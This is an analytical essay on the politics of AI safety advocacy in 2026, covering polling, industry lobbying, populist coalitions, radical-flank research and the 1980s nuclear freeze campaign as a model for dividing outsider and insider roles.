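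Republicans are much closer to Democrats when pollsters ask whether there should be rules. Wiblin cites a finding that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows down. He doesn't give the question's wording, but the figures match a Gallup poll from spring 2025. It asked people to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Some people who chose the rules may have been thinking mainly about their personal data.

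Just before the election, the Alliance for Secure AI found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, Steinhauser told Giella (2026) in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The high figure is unsurprising, because few people would probably tell a pollster that they wanted a candidate who opposed AI safety.

The parties' voters differ by about 9 points on whether to have AI rules but by 26 points on whether AI affected their vote. The second gap matters more for a veto override. A Republican senator who votes against Trump on AI risks angering the president's supporters, and most of the senator's own voters say AI was not a major factor in their vote.

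Anton Leicht has become more hopeful about lawmakers since 2025. In August 2026 he told the podcast ChinaTalk that politicians in both parties were avoiding the subject until they could see how it had affected the midterms. He expected them to conclude after that that they couldn't face another election having done nothing.

The AI industry has a lot of money to spend on influencing Congress and the states. By spring 2026, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. On the other side, Anthropic said in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. These are not final totals, but even Leading the Future's lower figure is almost four times Anthropic's gift.

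Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres despite industry spending, but those measures do not restrict frontier models. Leading the Future backs candidates of both parties, so it did not necessarily lose when the Democrats won. Its threat to spend against a politician may influence more votes than its advertisements do, an effect that election results would not show.

Giving money to one party is more obviously risky, because that party may lose. The Senate Leadership Fund, one of the Republican groups that Anthropic's Tom Brown has supported, spent heavily on the Alaska Senate race and lost, as CBS News' *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026) reports. Any goodwill Brown gained was with a party that was about to lose control of both chambers of Congress.

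### What populist allies cost

Sanders and Steve Bannon both warned a Washington gathering about AI companies in September, and they are part of a wider attempt to unite the left and the populist right. Humans First, which organised the letter from Trump's allies, also employs Alex McCoy as its "Head of Left Coalition". Both wings think a few rich companies have too much power, but they agree less on foreign policy. In April Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. Bannon is unlikely to join such an effort because he has spent years attacking the Chinese government.

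McCoy told Transformer that the subject of extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. He thinks the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that any law will leave out safety advocates' concerns if they don't join in. Leicht fears that joining in would have the same result, because the demands that draw a crowd could displace the ones about extinction. He also thinks a badly run campaign could damage what he considers the field's best assets, its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

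Transformer replies to Leicht that existential risk already came last among the public's AI concerns in a 2025 poll, so advocates may need a coalition to be heard at all. That is a good reason to look for allies, but those allies might not defend a clause on frontier models if a bill ran short of votes. Advocates can reduce this risk by joining campaigns for measures that serve both their own aims and their allies'. A law that makes developers liable for the harm they cause would help a parent worried about chatbots and might also make a company more careful with a dangerous model. A ban on new data centres, by contrast, wouldn't require companies to test their existing models.

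Allies can also say things that an advocate can't defend, and a group can't control who reads its warnings. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the companies down. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

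An alliance with the left might also require some distance from Anthropic. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast, rather than because they fear their own models. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs [effective altruists] are the devil". An advocate who joins these critics could lose Anthropic as an ally, and it has more access to officials than anyone else arguing for safety.

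### How extremists affect moderates

The more extreme groups in a social movement are called its radical flank. They can harm the moderates by making the whole movement look dangerous. They can also help, either by making the moderates look reasonable in comparison or by frightening officials into dealing with the moderates.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group. They also read about a second group, whose tactics or aims were radical for some participants and moderate for others. When the second group used radical tactics,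 such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. Radical aims did not have this effect.

That last result matters for AI because most of the movement's radicals have extreme aims but ordinary tactics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, want to stop frontier development everywhere, and they pursue this by writing books and speaking at peaceful protests. The experiments are not evidence that their demands make METR or the Center for AI Safety more popular. The experiments also don't justify violence, which is wrong regardless of its effect on public support. They measured support for the moderate group in a short survey, so they can't show how a real attack would affect the policies that both groups want.

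The comparison also works only if people can tell the two groups apart. Participants read about each group by name, whereas Sacks presents them to his audience as a single "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### The nuclear freeze and Ronald Reagan

The participants in the experiments were ordinary people, not officials, so the results don't cover fear of the radicals. A better test is the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and suggested in 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating its sincere supporters, a claim that resembles what Trump says about AI safety.

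The nuclear freeze campaign was far bigger than anything AI safety advocates have organised. As many as a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That November, voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze on the ballot approved it, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The Senate rejected it, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. But Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, took a much more conciliatory tone from January 1984, and in 1987 signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

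Historians disagree about why Reagan changed course. In *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), Lawrence Wittner gives much of the credit to the protest movement in America and Europe. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that Reagan had become frightened of an accidental war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. Others credit Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, or think Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to negotiate.

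The timing suggests that the freeze campaign and Gorbachev explain different parts of Reagan's turn to arms control. Gorbachev took power in 1985, so he can't explain the talks of 1982 or the speech of January 1984, but the protests were at their height when the talks began. The campaign had faded by 1987, so it explains that year's treaty less well. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years, and the campaign may have pushed him towards something he already half wanted. By contrast, Trump has given little sign of privately wanting to slow AI down.

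Members of Congress also used the pressure from the nuclear freeze campaign. In 1983 a group of moderate House Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, supported Reagan's new MX missile in return for a more flexible US position in the arms talks. This infuriated many freeze supporters, who had been trying to stop the missile. But Reagan needed the moderates' votes partly because the campaign had made other Democrats unwilling to vote for it.

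### Dividing the work

The freeze suggests that AI safety advocates could divide their work, with outsiders making it politically risky for officials to do nothing and insiders offering them something specific to do. The revival of the testing order in the spring of 2026 is not a clear example of this, because there is little evidence that public demand influenced Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, who had wanted an order anyway.

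This arrangement fails if officials punish the insiders for what the outsiders do. The September memo linking Dario Amodei to effective altruism clearly suggests that some would. But Brown still got his call with Howard Lutnick and Emil Michael after Amodei's essay, so officials apparently distinguish between advocates when they like one of them or need something.

They would have a better excuse for not doing so if the two groups had secretly agreed on their roles. An adviser who helped plan a campaign against officials while telling them she wasn't involved would be deceiving them, and if they found out, Sacks would have his proof. But groups can do different work without planning it together. A tester at the Commerce centre can truthfully say that she doesn't speak for Sanders. It is much harder for one organisation to advise Bessent while running advertisements against Trump.

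The most visible link between the groups is their funding. So many have taken money from Coefficient Giving that officials can point to a common funder even when two groups disagree about nearly everything. A funder that supports both advisers to the government and protests against it should expect officials to notice, and may do better to leave one of the two to other donors.
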